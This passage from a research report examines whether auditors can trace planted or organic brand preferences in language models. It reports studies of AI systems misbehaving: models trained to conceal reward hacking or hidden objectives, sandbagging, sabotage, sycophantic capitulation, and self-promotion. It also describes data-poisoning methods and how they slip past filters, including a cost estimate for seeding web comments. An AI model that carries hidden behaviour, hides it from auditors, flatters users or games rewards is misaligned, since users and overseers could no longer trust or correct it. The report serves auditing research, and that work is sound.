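Chaudhari and colleagues tested whether a developer could have screened out the planted examples. One common filter removes text with high perplexity, meaning text that a language model predicts poorly. The planted answers had an average perplexity of 7.8, compared with 14.1 for ordinary ones, so this filter would have removed the ordinary ones first. Three standard bias detectors, which look for toxic or demeaning language, also failed. The researchers then had another language model rate each example for bias of any kind, and the planted examples got much the same scores as clean ones.

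These failures matter more to a developer, who has to screen for any possible advertiser, than to an auditor who already suspects Gibble and can search the data for its name. Chaudhari and colleagues point out that someone who knew the bias could find the examples by reading them or by asking a model to look for it. For developers, they suggest rules for each task, such as forbidding review summaries from recommending alternative products.

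An auditor may also be able to find planted content without the training data. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) compares fine-tuned models with their base models. The method finds the tasks on which the two models' predictions differ most, then looks for words that recur in the fine-tuned model's answers but never appear in the base model's. When the planted content appeared in at least 60% of answers, the method identified the right task for 45 of 53 models. It wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models.

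However, the method missed two of the three strongly affected models whose planted word was "Birds", because the base model also used that word. It could miss Tallybrook for the same reason if the base model already recommended it occasionally.

### Tracing 25 examples

When so few examples cause a preference, each can have a large effect. Suppose the teacher would otherwise have promoted Gibble in one review summary in 10,000. Raising that rate to 69.4% increases the log-odds by about 10, or an average of 0.4 for each of the 25 examples. In the earlier pretraining illustration, the extra copies of one Tallybrook page added only 0.0014. Methods that rank individual documents should therefore be much more likely to find the Gibble examples than 500 slightly upweighted web pages.

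The effect of removing one example could still be much smaller than 0.4. With 75 planted examples instead of 25, the share of answers promoting Gibble rose only to somewhere above 80%, so the later examples probably added less than the first ones. Removing one example might barely change the model when 24 others still promote Gibble. The teacher also trained on its data ten times, and influence scores tend to shrink for examples that a model has learned well.

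Chaudhari and colleagues tested filters rather than attribution methods, but Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test of attribution methods on other planted data in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*. They planted 250 examples among 5,000 to make models behave badly when a prompt contained a trigger phrase. Standard influence functions did about as well as chance, with planted examples making up 4% to 6% of their top 250. The researchers' own method, which compares activations and their gradients, raised that share to more than 99%.

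That result may overstate how well the method would work in an audit. The method relies partly on the model's activations at the end of the prompt, and the shared trigger probably made the planted prompts look alike. Gibble's examples had no trigger, and their prompts were ordinary product reviews. An auditor would want to see the method find examples like those before relying on it.

### After distillation

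The 25 planted examples are not in the student's training data, which contains only the teacher's answers. Suppose a start-up distils a shopping assistant from a commercial model whose developer took money from Tallybrook. The start-up gives an auditor its weights, training data and logs. A perfect attribution method would trace the assistant's preference to hundreds of answers recommending Tallybrook, all written by the commercial model. To find out why the commercial model wrote them, the auditor would need that model's training data, which belongs to another company.

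Retraining has the same limit. If the auditor deleted the Tallybrook answers and retrained the assistant, a drop in recommendations would show that the assistant had learned the preference from its teacher. To test the original cause, the auditor would have to remove the suspect data from the teacher's training set, retrain the teacher, regenerate all the answers and retrain the assistant.

A study of image generators provides some direct evidence that distillation hides individual sources. *Distributional Statistics Restore Training Data Auditability in One-step Distilled Diffusion Models* (2025) tested methods for identifying which images a model trained on. The methods worked on the teacher, but they did little better than guessing when used on the student to identify the teacher's images. A statistical trace of the teacher's dataset as a whole survived in the student, so an auditor might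 still be able to link a student to a large collection of data. It is unclear whether this carries over to language models.

It is sometimes possible to identify the teacher, at least. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, compare the grammatical patterns in a student's answers with those of several possible teachers. They tested 12 public models that other developers had made by further training students of DeepSeek-R1. The method picked DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher for all 12, using only the models' answers.

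An auditor could use this to learn which company to ask next, but not which of that company's documents caused a preference. The method also works only if the right teacher is among its candidates, and it may confuse related models with each other. A student's developer may be reluctant to help because, as Jang and colleagues note, Anthropic and OpenAI prohibit using their models' outputs to train competing models.

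Openness doesn't solve the problem either. OLMo 2's public training data includes answers from GPT-4o, and OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4o's training data.

### How much text it takes in pretraining

Gibble's examples were part of a small fine-tuning dataset. A pretraining corpus is much larger, but it may not require more planted text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights to produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase. For every size of model, 250 planted documents were enough and 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Anthropic, which took part in the study, cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more complex behaviours.

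A brand preference is probably harder to implant than a triggered behaviour. A made-up trigger appears almost nowhere else in the corpus, so almost no other text trains the model to respond to it differently. A preference for Tallybrook has to affect answers to ordinary questions about accounting software, which thousands of other documents also influence. An auditor would notice the preference more easily, though, because ordinary questions would reveal it without anyone having to guess a trigger.

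*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) directly tested preferences that need no trigger. Conversations favouring one product over another, such as HP printers over Epson ones, made up 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus. The models still leaned towards the chosen products after SFT and DPO on clean data. But 0.1% of that corpus is 100 million tokens, apparently shared among 100 comparisons, and the paper tested smaller amounts only for an attack that makes the model output gibberish when it sees a trigger.

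Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, did try smaller amounts for brands. They planted text favouring one of two rivals, such as Citroen over Renault or Boeing over Airbus, and measured how often the model gave the chosen brand a higher probability. These are the results for their largest model, which had 1.3 billion weights:

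| Planted share of pretraining tokens | After pretraining | After SFT on clean data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 51.3% |
| 0.001% | 63.7% | 53.6% |
| 0.01% | 71.2% | 54.6% |
| 0.1% | 71.5% | 54.0% |

The smallest amount of planted text was about 520,000 tokens, slightly more than the roughly 420,000 in 250 of Souly and colleagues' documents. Those documents reliably implanted a triggered behaviour, whereas the Gibble text shifted brand preference by 11 percentage points, of which about 2 remained after fine-tuning. Planting 100 times as much Gibble text left hardly more. The smallest models kept more of the preference, so it might fade even further in a larger commercial model. However, Zhang and colleagues found lasting preferences in models with up to 7 billion weights, so the result may also depend on how the developer fine-tunes the model.

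What a model has already learned also affects how easily new text can change its answers. *Layer of Truth* (2025) continued pretraining existing models on text that contradicted facts they had learned. At a poison ratio of 0.1, the models preferred the false answer only 5% to 9% of the time, and this rose above 55% only at a ratio of 0.9. A vendor trying to displace a well-known market leader may face similar resistance, while an unknown vendor in a niche with little competing text would have an easier time.

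Together, these results suggest that a company with a developer's cooperation would do better to pay for fine-tuning examples, as in the Gibble scenario, than for a few hundred pretraining documents. A company without that cooperation could try to bribe a contractor, or put text on the web and hope the developer collects it.

### Text that outsiders place on the web

Graf and colleagues estimated how often a comment posted on someone else's website would end up in a training corpus. They examined about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for pretraining, and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then inserted text into saved copies of such pages, without posting anything on real sites. The text survived conversion to plain text 71.9% of the time, and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the filters that Ai2 uses for its Dolma 3 corpus.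 The overall chance for a page is

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013,

or about 0.13%. At that rate, someone would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the corpus. That is a lot of work for a person but may be feasible with automated posting. The true number could be higher, because only about 23% of the pages with comment systems let people post without an account, and some sites block automated posts.

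Ordinary online advertising doesn't have this effect. Graf and colleagues checked more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements, because the ads load separately from the page. They left out sponsored articles, which publishers include in the page itself. The texts that *Time* sells to advertisers for AI crawlers are closer to those articles than to banner ads.

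Some developers also use a language model to rewrite web pages before training on them. When the researchers tested this, about 65% of the planted brand claims survived the rewriting. An auditor might then find a recommendation for Tallybrook in the corpus that doesn't match any page on the web, which would make it harder to identify who wrote the original.

Suppose the auditor overcomes these problems and traces a model's preference to 300 web pages with comments praising Tallybrook. A marketing agency may have posted the comments without the developer's knowledge, or Tallybrook may have paid the developer to sample those pages more often. Attribution would point to the same pages in either case. Finding many copies of a comment wouldn't show that the developer was paid, since an agency can post the same text on thousands of sites.

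The same ambiguity applies to fine-tuning data. The 25 Gibble examples would look the same whether Gibble had bribed a contractor or the developer had ordered them for a paying customer.

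## Brand preferences that arose with almost no brand data in OLMo 3 and Tulu 3

A search for Gibble's name would have found the examples that promoted it, but real models also have brand preferences that such a search can't explain. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, asked 102 models about 42 kinds of product, from soda to cloud services. The models most often named Nike when asked for a running shoe brand, but Brooks when asked to recommend one and then pick a favourite. In the open models whose training Parikh could follow, preferences like this one grew during DPO, although the DPO data contained almost no brand recommendations.

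### From naming a brand to picking one

Parikh asked about each category in four ways. Three were requests for a single name: "Name a running shoe brand", "Choose a running shoe brand" and "Can you recommend a running shoe brand?" The fourth had two turns, a request for a recommendation followed by "Which one would you pick?"

| Question | How often a model gave the brand it usually named | Categories, out of 42, where the models' top answer differed from the brand they named |
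|---|---|---|
| Name | 89% | 0 |
| Choose | 73% | 6 |
| Recommend | 57% | 16 |
| Recommend, then pick | 31% | 26 |

Models from different developers tended to switch to the same new brand. They switched from Chrome to Firefox, from Delta to Singapore Airlines and from WhatsApp to Signal. In project management software, the category closest to Tallybrook's, they switched from Trello to Asana. The named brands are market leaders, while most of the picks are smaller brands with a specialist following. Random variation is unlikely to explain the switches, because when Parikh split the answers to the naming question in half, both halves had the same top brand in every category.

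An auditor who only counted brand mentions would miss much of this. In the two-turn conversations, the brand a model usually named was still on its list of recommendations 83% of the time, but the model picked it only 31% of the time.

The preferences also seem to be in the weights. In a spot check across 42 categories, Claude Opus 5.5 could search the web but never did. It still moved away from the named brand in 25 of the 26 categories where the models as a group did.

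### The shift during DPO

To find out when the preferences formed, Parikh tested three models with public checkpoints from every stage of training: OLMo 3 7B, OLMo 3.1 32B and Tulu 3 8B, which is built on Meta's Llama 3.1. Each checkpoint received the same list of three brands: the one that the 102 models usually named, the one they usually picked and another they often recommended. The question was "Which one would you pick?" Parikh started the reply with "I'd pick" and measured how likely each brand was to come next. Each list appeared in both orders, because models fresh from pretraining tend to favour whichever brand comes first.

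These are the probabilities of the usual pick relative to the usual named brand, averaged over the 26 categories where the two differ:

| Model | After pretraining | After SFT | Change during DPO | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 58% | 52% | +24 points | +16 to +33 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 54% | 58% | +11 points | +6 to +16 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 63% | 57% | +16 points | +7 to +25 |

The preferences changed little during SFT or the reinforcement learning that followed DPO. The rise at DPO was smaller, at 9 to 14 points, when Parikh replaced the fixed lists with lists generated by the SFT checkpoints. The intervals reflect variation between product categories but not between training runs, since Ai2 trained each model once.

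These preferences were partly present before DPO. Tulu's pretrained model completed "If you want a good web browser, I recommend" with Firefox in 13 of 20 samples, but completed "A well-known web browser is" with Chrome half the time. Web pages that give advice probably favour different brands from pages that merely mention a product, and DPO seems to have made the model draw more on the advice. If so, the preference for Firefox comes from both pretraining text that links Firefox with advice and preference data that strengthens the link. An auditor who examined only the DPO data would miss the role of the pretraining text.

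The result for OLMo 3 7B depends on the measure. On the lists from its own SFT checkpoint, the probability of the usual pick rose from 37% to 51% during DPO. But when Parikh had the model write out its answers, it chose that brand 34% of the time before DPO, 36% after DPO and 42% after reinforcement learning. An auditor who compared only written answers would have blamed reinforcement learning. In the other two models, both the written answers and the probabilities changed during DPO.

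### Three answers in 260,000 pairs

Parikh then searched the public training data for requests that mentioned one of the 26 product categories and an advice word such as "recommend" or "best", and noted the first brand in each answer. In OLMo 3's 260,000 preference pairs, the usual pick came first in three accepted answers and one rejected answer, while the market leader came first in five of each. The usual picks therefore had a net advantage of two pairs across all 26 categories.

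The SFT data contained more brand recommendations, and they favoured the market leaders by 43 to 8. If explicit recommendations had produced the preferences, the models should have moved towards the leaders during SFT and stayed there.

The search can't rule out less direct links. It would miss a short story whose heroine runs in Brooks shoes, or an essay on privacy that praises Firefox when no one asked for a browser. It would also miss data unrelated to brands that trains the model to favour a certain kind of answer.

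Parikh's results outside commerce suggest that something like this happened. OLMo 3 7B's probability of choosing pesto when asked to pick a sauce rose from 5% after pretraining to 27% after SFT and 67% after DPO, while ketchup's fell from 72% to 6%. DPO produced similar shifts in all three models across 23 everyday categories, such as trees, smells and animals. Probably nobody paid for a model to prefer one tree to another. Since the brand preferences changed at the same stage and in a similar way, they are probably organic too.

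### Did the judge pass on its taste?

Parikh suspects that the preferences come from the models that judge which answers are better. For Tulu 3, that model was GPT-4o, which rated answers from a pool of 22 models. Parikh looked at categories where GPT-4o recommends a different brand from the one Tulu's pretrained model favoured, and had Tulu choose between the two. During DPO, Tulu's choices moved 8 points towards GPT-4o's brand, with a 90% interval of 2 to 14 points.

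Another explanation for those 8 points is that GPT-4o probably shares many of its picks with the other models, so anything that moved Tulu towards the common choice would also have moved it towards GPT-4o's. Parikh also had to use the current GPT-4o, not the version that rated the data in 2024. A better test would be to have a different judge rate the same answers, repeat DPO and see whether the picks change.

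The OLMo results don't support the idea. Ai2 used no judge for half of the models' preference pairs. It accepted an answer from Qwen3-32B, a capable Chinese model, and rejected one from a much smaller model. When Parikh treated Qwen3-32B's preferred brands as the teacher's preferences, the two OLMo models moved by −4 and +3 points, and both intervals included zero.

A judge model can pass on a planted preference through its ratings alone. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a model write lists of numbers. A second copy of the model, instructed to love a particular animal, scored each list by how much the instruction raised the list's probability. DPO on preference pairs built from these scores made the first copy prefer that animal more than a control model did, and swapping the labels made it prefer the animal less. The effect was weak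 for one of the three animals tested.

In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) found a similar effect in reinforcement learning, where the student learned only from a judge's scores on the student's own invented words and numbers. They established the effect in 18 of the 46 settings they could test. To illustrate its size, they describe an effect that changes the relative likelihood of two animals' names by about 7%. They detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family.

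That last result is a problem for Parikh's explanation because GPT-4o and Tulu belong to different model families. But GPT-4o was rating real answers, so it could have favored visible qualities such as an independent or well-informed tone. If Tulu learned to sound like a knowledgeable friend, it might also have learned to recommend what such a friend would. This would require no hidden signal, but nobody has shown that it happened.

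The evidence on brands comes from one study by a single author, who used Claude to help run the tests and draft the text, though several Claude models were among those tested. The three open models also share much of their training recipe. The preference for specialist brands is well supported because it appears across 102 models, but the explanation of its origin is much less certain.

### How unrelated data can change a preference

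Parikh's finding is easier to believe because researchers had already produced such effects on purpose. Cloud and colleagues reported the best-known example, called subliminal learning, in 2025. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, a set of lecture notes by Syla and Li (2026), describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love owls and then have it write sequences of random-looking numbers. They train a student model on the numbers, which never mention owls. The student becomes much more likely to answer "owl" when asked for its favourite animal.

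The lecture was about a paper of the same name, in which Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) propose a general explanation. Write s for an instruction, p for a prompt and r for a response. Their hypothesis is that

log P(r | s, p) ≈ φ(s) · ψ(p, r),

where φ turns the instruction into a vector of about 10,000 numbers and ψ does the same for the prompt and response. Write φ(∅) for the vector when there is no instruction. The effect of the instruction is then a direction, v = φ(s) − φ(∅), and

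log P(r | s, p) − log P(r | p) ≈ v · ψ(p, r).

The left side measures how much more likely the instruction makes a response. It is large for "I really love owls" and tiny but usually positive for a list of numbers written by an owl-loving teacher, because the teacher wrote what the instruction made more likely. Training on thousands of these lists roughly adds up their tiny effects, so the student ends up behaving a little as if it had received the instruction.

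In preference data, what counts is the difference between the two answers:

score = v · [ψ(p, accepted answer) − ψ(p, rejected answer)].

Suppose 51% of OLMo 3's 260,000 pairs push the model slightly towards Tallybrook and 49% push it equally hard the other way. The surplus is 5,200 pairs, about ten times what chance would typically produce. But even an auditor who could see which way each pair pushes, and checked 1,000 of them, would on average find 510 pushing towards Tallybrook and 490 pushing away, a split well within the range of chance. Reading the pairs for their meaning would reveal even less.

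Each pair would have to contribute very little to produce the shift Parikh measured. The rise from 52% to 76% in OLMo 3 7B is about 1.07 in log-odds. Divided equally among 260,000 pairs, that is about 0.000004 per pair, roughly 100,000 times less than the average Gibble example contributed. The comparison is rough because it treats an average over 26 categories as a single preference.

Aden-Ali and colleagues tested their explanation by scoring the pairs in ordinary preference datasets for a chosen instruction and training student models on only the highest-scoring pairs. One student learned to respond in Spanish from data that contained no Spanish, and others acquired a different persona or a preference for an animal. The effects carried over to students from other model families.

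A developer could do the same for a sponsor. It could score its existing pairs for the instruction "Recommend Tallybrook" and upweight the highest-scoring ones by sampling them more often. Every pair would be genuine, and none would have to mention accounting. The developer could also give the judge a hidden instruction to favour Tallybrook. In both cases, Tallybrook's name might not appear in the data, so failing to find it wouldn't clear the developer. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) also found in *Phantom Transfer* that planted preferences can survive attempts to filter them out of the data.

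It's less clear that a sponsor would want to buy this kind of influence. The method might not work for an obscure vendor that the model knows little about, while Gibble's 25 explicit examples had a large and reliable effect. A sponsor would mainly be attracted to the method because it is easier to hide.

The number experiments, in particular, may have little bearing on commercial training. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small add-on to the weights. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and it usually weakened or vanished when the system prompt differed between training and testing. They didn't find it at all in Llama 3.1, the model Tulu 3 is based on.

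Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, trace the problem to how the student trains. They could recover the teacher's favourite animal from number data that had failed to change a student, and small changes to the training then made the same data work on Llama models. They also repeated the preference-pair selection with five students, including Llama 3.1, and all five picked up the intended trait. The preference-pair experiments are therefore the more relevant warning for an auditor.

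### Sycophancy from the same preference data

The closest parallel to Parikh's finding involves the same OLMo 3 data but a different behaviour. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked the model factual questions it could answer correctly, then had the user dispute its answers. OLMo 3 7B abandoned its correct answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% of the time after.

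The data contained no examples of this. Only 4% of the pairs were multi-turn conversations, and the user corrected a fact in just 11 of them, usually to point out something the assistant had missed. The accepted answers were no more agreeable in general than the rejected ones.

Blank and colleagues tried to trace the behaviour with the probe method that had worked on OLMo 2's harmful answers, but removing the 60,000 highest-scoring pairs didn't reduce the behaviour. With Ai2's training settings, the 25,000 pairs most aligned with an instruction to be sycophantic had no more effect than 25,000 random pairs. But about 75,000 random pairs from the half of the data written by the two Qwen models produced the full effect, so an auditor could delete most of the dataset and still see the behaviour.

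Changing who wrote the answers made a large difference. Qwen3-32B, which wrote the accepted answers in that half, gives in to users 22.5 times as often as the small model that wrote the rejected ones. Blank and colleagues trained 15 models on answers from different pairs of teachers, and the log ratio of the teachers' rates of giving in accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' rates. The student seems to have learned the difference between its teachers, even from answers where neither was sycophantic.

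This is encouraging for an auditor who can retrain, because replacing one teacher or judge with another can reveal a cause that no ranking of individual examples would. But Parikh's null result for Qwen3-32B suggests that a teacher's favourite brands may be a poor guide to which brands the student learns to favour.

### Preferences that look bought

An auditor who followed the steps that worked on OLMo 2 would find Brooks suspicious because the model prefers it to the market leader, the preference grew sharply during one stage of training, and the data contains no obvious explanation for it. However, the model's preference for pesto fits the same pattern.

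This could mislead an auditor. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that vendors have bought one in every 1,000 brand preferences, and the auditor flags every category in which models pick a different brand from the one they name. Even if this catches every bought preference, it will also flag about 62% of organic ones, the rate Parikh found (26 in 42). A flagged preference then has about a 0.16% chance of having been bought, compared with 0.1% before the test.

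Comparing models from different developers helps somewhat. If every developer's models recommend Tallybrook, a secret deal with one developer is an unlikely explanation, though the preference could spread from a paid developer's model to others that use it as a teacher or judge.

A preference that only one developer's models show isn't proof of a deal either. When Parikh asked models to recommend an AI assistant, Anthropic's models recommended Claude in 92% of their answers, while other developers' models recommended it in 15%. There is no evidence that anyone paid for this preference, and Anthropic wouldn't need to buy promotion in its own models. It could have trained them to promote Claude, which Qiu and Mei would call self-preferencing, but the gap may also be a side effect of training them to identify as Claude.

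*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) supports the innocent explanation. Researchers told GPT-4o and a Gemini model which assistant they were, sometimes falsely, and asked them to evaluate job candidates or software. In 20 of 24 tests, the models rated the option matching their assigned identity significantly higher. An auditor could likewise tell Claude that it is another assistant and see whether the 92% falls. Parikh also found that Google's models recommend Google's search engine and Chrome less often than other companies' models do, so developers don't seem to favour their own products consistently.

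Models can also choose a well-known brand so consistently that it looks like the result of an exclusive contract. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) had three commercial models choose among ten skincare products with the same price, rating, number of reviews and ingredients. One product had a real brand name, such as CeraVe, and the other nine had invented names. The models chose the real brand in all 670 trials, compared with the roughly 10% expected by chance.

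The preference was fragile, however, and the real brand's name mattered mainly when the products were otherwise nearly equal. Chu and Hou estimate that, in comparisons between two products, the invented brand would win half the time if it was rated just 0.075 stars higher or priced about 7% lower. When the invented brand was clearly better, it won about 97% of the time.

This fits with Parikh's results, even though Parikh's models moved away from market leaders, because Brooks and Firefox are also familiar names. Chu and Hou's challengers, by contrast, didn't exist, so their experiment doesn't show how a model chooses between two established vendors.

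An auditor could still use the design to measure how strong a preference is, by giving Ledgerby a slightly better rating than Tallybrook and widening the gap until the model changes its recommendation. If one developer's model switched only at a half-star gap when others switched at a tenth of a star, that would be worth investigating. But models also differ for ordinary reasons. At the smallest rating advantage tested, GPT-4o-mini chose the invented brand 92% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 83%, but Claude Sonnet only 22%.

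### Searching for causes that never mention the brand

A keyword search such as BM25 can't find a cause that shares no words with the question. Influence functions and probes could in principle find one, because they compare how training examples affect the model, whatever the examples are about.

In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tested several influence methods on number sequences generated by teacher models with a preference for a particular animal. They ranked the data by its estimated influence on that preference, then trained one student model on the top tenth and another on the bottom tenth. If the ranking was accurate, the first student should have shown the preference much more strongly than the second.

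On a Qwen model, EK-FAC, the refined version of K-FAC, worked well for dogs and less well for elephants. On OLMo 3 7B, methods that ranked whole examples made a clear difference only for dogs. Ranking individual tokens worked better, and with EK-FAC the gap between the two students ranged from 25% to 130% of the full effect of training. Weckbecker and colleagues found no consistent explanation for the failures, so an auditor couldn't tell in advance whether a result was reliable.

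Their test was also easier than a real audit in one way, since every example came from a teacher with the preference. In a real preference dataset, a faint push towards Brooks would be mixed with much stronger pushes towards longer, clearer or more accurate answers.

Hu and colleagues instead try to describe a whole dataset's effect in words. Their method, SALVE, looks for the instruction that would make a copy of the model not trained on the dataset most likely to produce the dataset's answers. It first finds a set of vectors that do this, then prompts the model to express them as text and keeps the sentences that fit the data best. On number sequences from teacher models that had been told to love an animal, 18 of 20 runs produced an instruction that named the animal.

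SALVE also worked on some preference data. Hu and colleagues selected 25,000 pairs from a set of 740,000 to make models sycophantic or malicious. For almost all of the five students, at least one of three runs recovered an instruction that clearly described the trait. On randomly chosen pairs, the method nearly always returned something generic.

If the developer had favoured certain pairs for Tallybrook's benefit, an auditor who knew which ones could run SALVE on them and on a random set, then check whether only the favoured pairs produced an instruction about Tallybrook. But SALVE gave generic results on random pairs, which suggests it would miss a faint organic preference like the one for Brooks. It is also less reliable when the trait didn't come from a written instruction.

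The scores that Aden-Ali and colleagues use to select data could serve as another check. An auditor could score every pair for "Recommend Tallybrook", add up the scores, and do the same for a dozen rivals. An unusually high total for Tallybrook would be a reason to examine how the developer chose or weighted the pairs. Because the total covers the whole dataset, it might reveal a signal spread too thinly for a ranking to find. However, a high total could also reflect a harmless association with Tallybrook's name.

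As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of any of these methods on the brand preferences in OLMo 3 or Tulu 3, although the checkpoints and preference data are public.

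## What auditors found with and without access to the training data

In most experiments so far, the researchers knew which behaviour they wanted to trace, but an auditor of a commercial model might have only a vague suspicion. Researchers study this situation with auditing games, in which one team plants a behaviour in a model and others try to find it without knowing what it is.

### Three of four teams

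Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran such a game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scores its answers, a habit known as reward hacking, and to conceal this objective. Four teams with different kinds of access then investigated the model. Three of them found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports in its summary of the game that methods using sparse autoencoders could recover the objective, but that asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions.

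Four results can't show how much each kind of access helped. A team may win because its members are more skilled, and nobody can play again once they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) gets round this by having AI agents play the same game many times. The agents could chat with the model, analyse its training data and inspect its activations. A single agent found the objective in 13% of runs, and often failed because it fixated on an early idea. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

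Anthropic found that interpretability tools and semantic search of the training data were key to winning. Interpretability tools help an auditor make sense of a model's activations. Semantic search finds passages by meaning, so the auditor doesn't need to guess the exact words. In one run, an agent used an interpretability tool to form the hypothesis that the model recommended bottled water too often, and then confirmed it. An auditor could discover a preference for Tallybrook in much the same way.

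This is the best evidence that access to the training data helps an auditor who doesn't know what to look for, but it comes from agents and may not carry over to people. Anthropic also tested the agents on the same game it used to develop them, so the success rates may be too high.

The search may also have been easier than a search for paid influence would be. Sheshadri and colleagues credit the game with inspiring their method of training models on documents that describe a behaviour. A semantic search of such data can return a written description of the behaviour the auditor is looking for, but a batch of DPO pairs that favour Tallybrook would contain no such description. Semantic search should still work well on explicit promotion like Gibble's, but not on a preference that arises from data that hardly mentions the brand.

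### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to compare auditing tools on more than one model. They trained versions of Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion weights, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, self-promotion or a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Some versions learned the behaviour from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned it from 40,000 documents that described it. The researchers then trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. Combining the 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of hiding them gave 56 models.

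An AI agent investigated each model through ordinary chat, usually with one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the researchers counted a success if any of them was right. They repeated this 16 times for each model and tool. These are some of the average success rates:

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
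| Chat, plus messages the model wrote in the user's place | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus answers whose opening words the auditor chose | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus conversations from another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus activations shifted towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools only changed how the agent prompted the model. They worked because a helper model wrote many varied prompts for them. Without the helper, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the agent used them poorly. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never tried that tool.

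Tools that used a model's activations helped the agent on some models and hurt it on others. On models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confessing, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by three or four percentage points. The agent could also misread good evidence. In one case, a sparse autoencoder showed features related to the input format of programming competitions, but the agent didn't work out that the model was cheating on programming tests.

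The agent's success depended heavily on how the model had been trained. Averaged over all the tools, it succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training against confessing. Paid examples that recommend Tallybrook would also be demonstrations, so an auditor shouldn't count on the higher figure. But the agent reliably found self-promotion through chat alone, because it appeared in ordinary answers. A preference for Tallybrook would also appear there if the auditor thought to ask about accounting software.

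One of the agent's tools revealed something about the training data without giving access to it. Some models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely noticed this through ordinary chat. When it used the tool to have these models write the user's messages, they generated messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. An auditor could likewise have a model generate messages from thousands of invented users and check whether small shops with bookkeeping problems appear unusually often.

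None of the AuditBench tools searched the training data, so the benchmark can't show how much a search would have added. Every model also had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark didn't test how often an agent would report one in a model that had none.

### Games with innocent models

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) did include clean models, to penalise auditors who raised false alarms. The other models were sandbagging, or performing worse than they could. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, black-box access wasn't enough to identify them. A brand audit would also need clean models, to avoid mistaking organic preferences for bought ones.

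Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested Anthropic's auditing procedure on two benign models and three they had trained to sabotage the company's work. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a human researcher then had two hours to review the results. The researcher classified all five models correctly.

The agent's overall report exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its summaries of individual conversations almost always noted the sabotage, but it lost that evidence when it combined thousands of summaries. The human found the sabotage by reading the conversations with the most suspicious scores. A narrow brand preference could be lost in the same way. If a model favoured Tallybrook only for users who ran small bakeries, its average across all software questions might look normal. However, the saboteurs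 in this game had not been trained to hide, so the perfect score doesn't show that the procedure would catch something a developer wanted to keep secret.

Lamerton and Roger found that auditors who questioned the model from outside uncovered a planted loyalty only once they knew whom it served, whereas auditors who read samples of the training data flagged planted examples. An auditor who already suspects Tallybrook therefore has an advantage. A regulator with no suspect would have to test many vendors, and would gain more from seeing the data.

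### A three-level audit of Bitcoin

Many auditors will have no training data. Wu (2026), in *Auditing Asset-Specific Preferences in Financial Large Language Models*, shows how much auditors can learn from the model alone. The study examines preferences for Bitcoin in models' answers and in the internals of one model, and how those internals affect financial advice.

For the first level, nine models ranked Bitcoin against seven alternatives, including cash, gold, US Treasury bills and a stock index fund. Wu asked for the ranking in eight ways, ten times per model.

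| The question was about | Bitcoin's average rank out of 8 | Bitcoin in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| A reserve asset | 6.1 | 2% |
| A store of value | 5.4 | 25% |
| Reliable money | 5.0 | 9% |
| A medium of exchange | 3.6 | 58% |
| Diversifying a portfolio | 3.1 | 66% |
| Investment return | 3.0 | 77% |
| A crisis or capital controls | 1.5 | 97% |
| An autonomous economic agent | 1.2 | 100% |

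Someone who asked only the last question would conclude that the models strongly favor Bitcoin, the opposite of what the first question alone would suggest. Parikh's models likewise named one running shoe but picked another. An auditor who reports a preference for a brand should therefore say which questions produced it.

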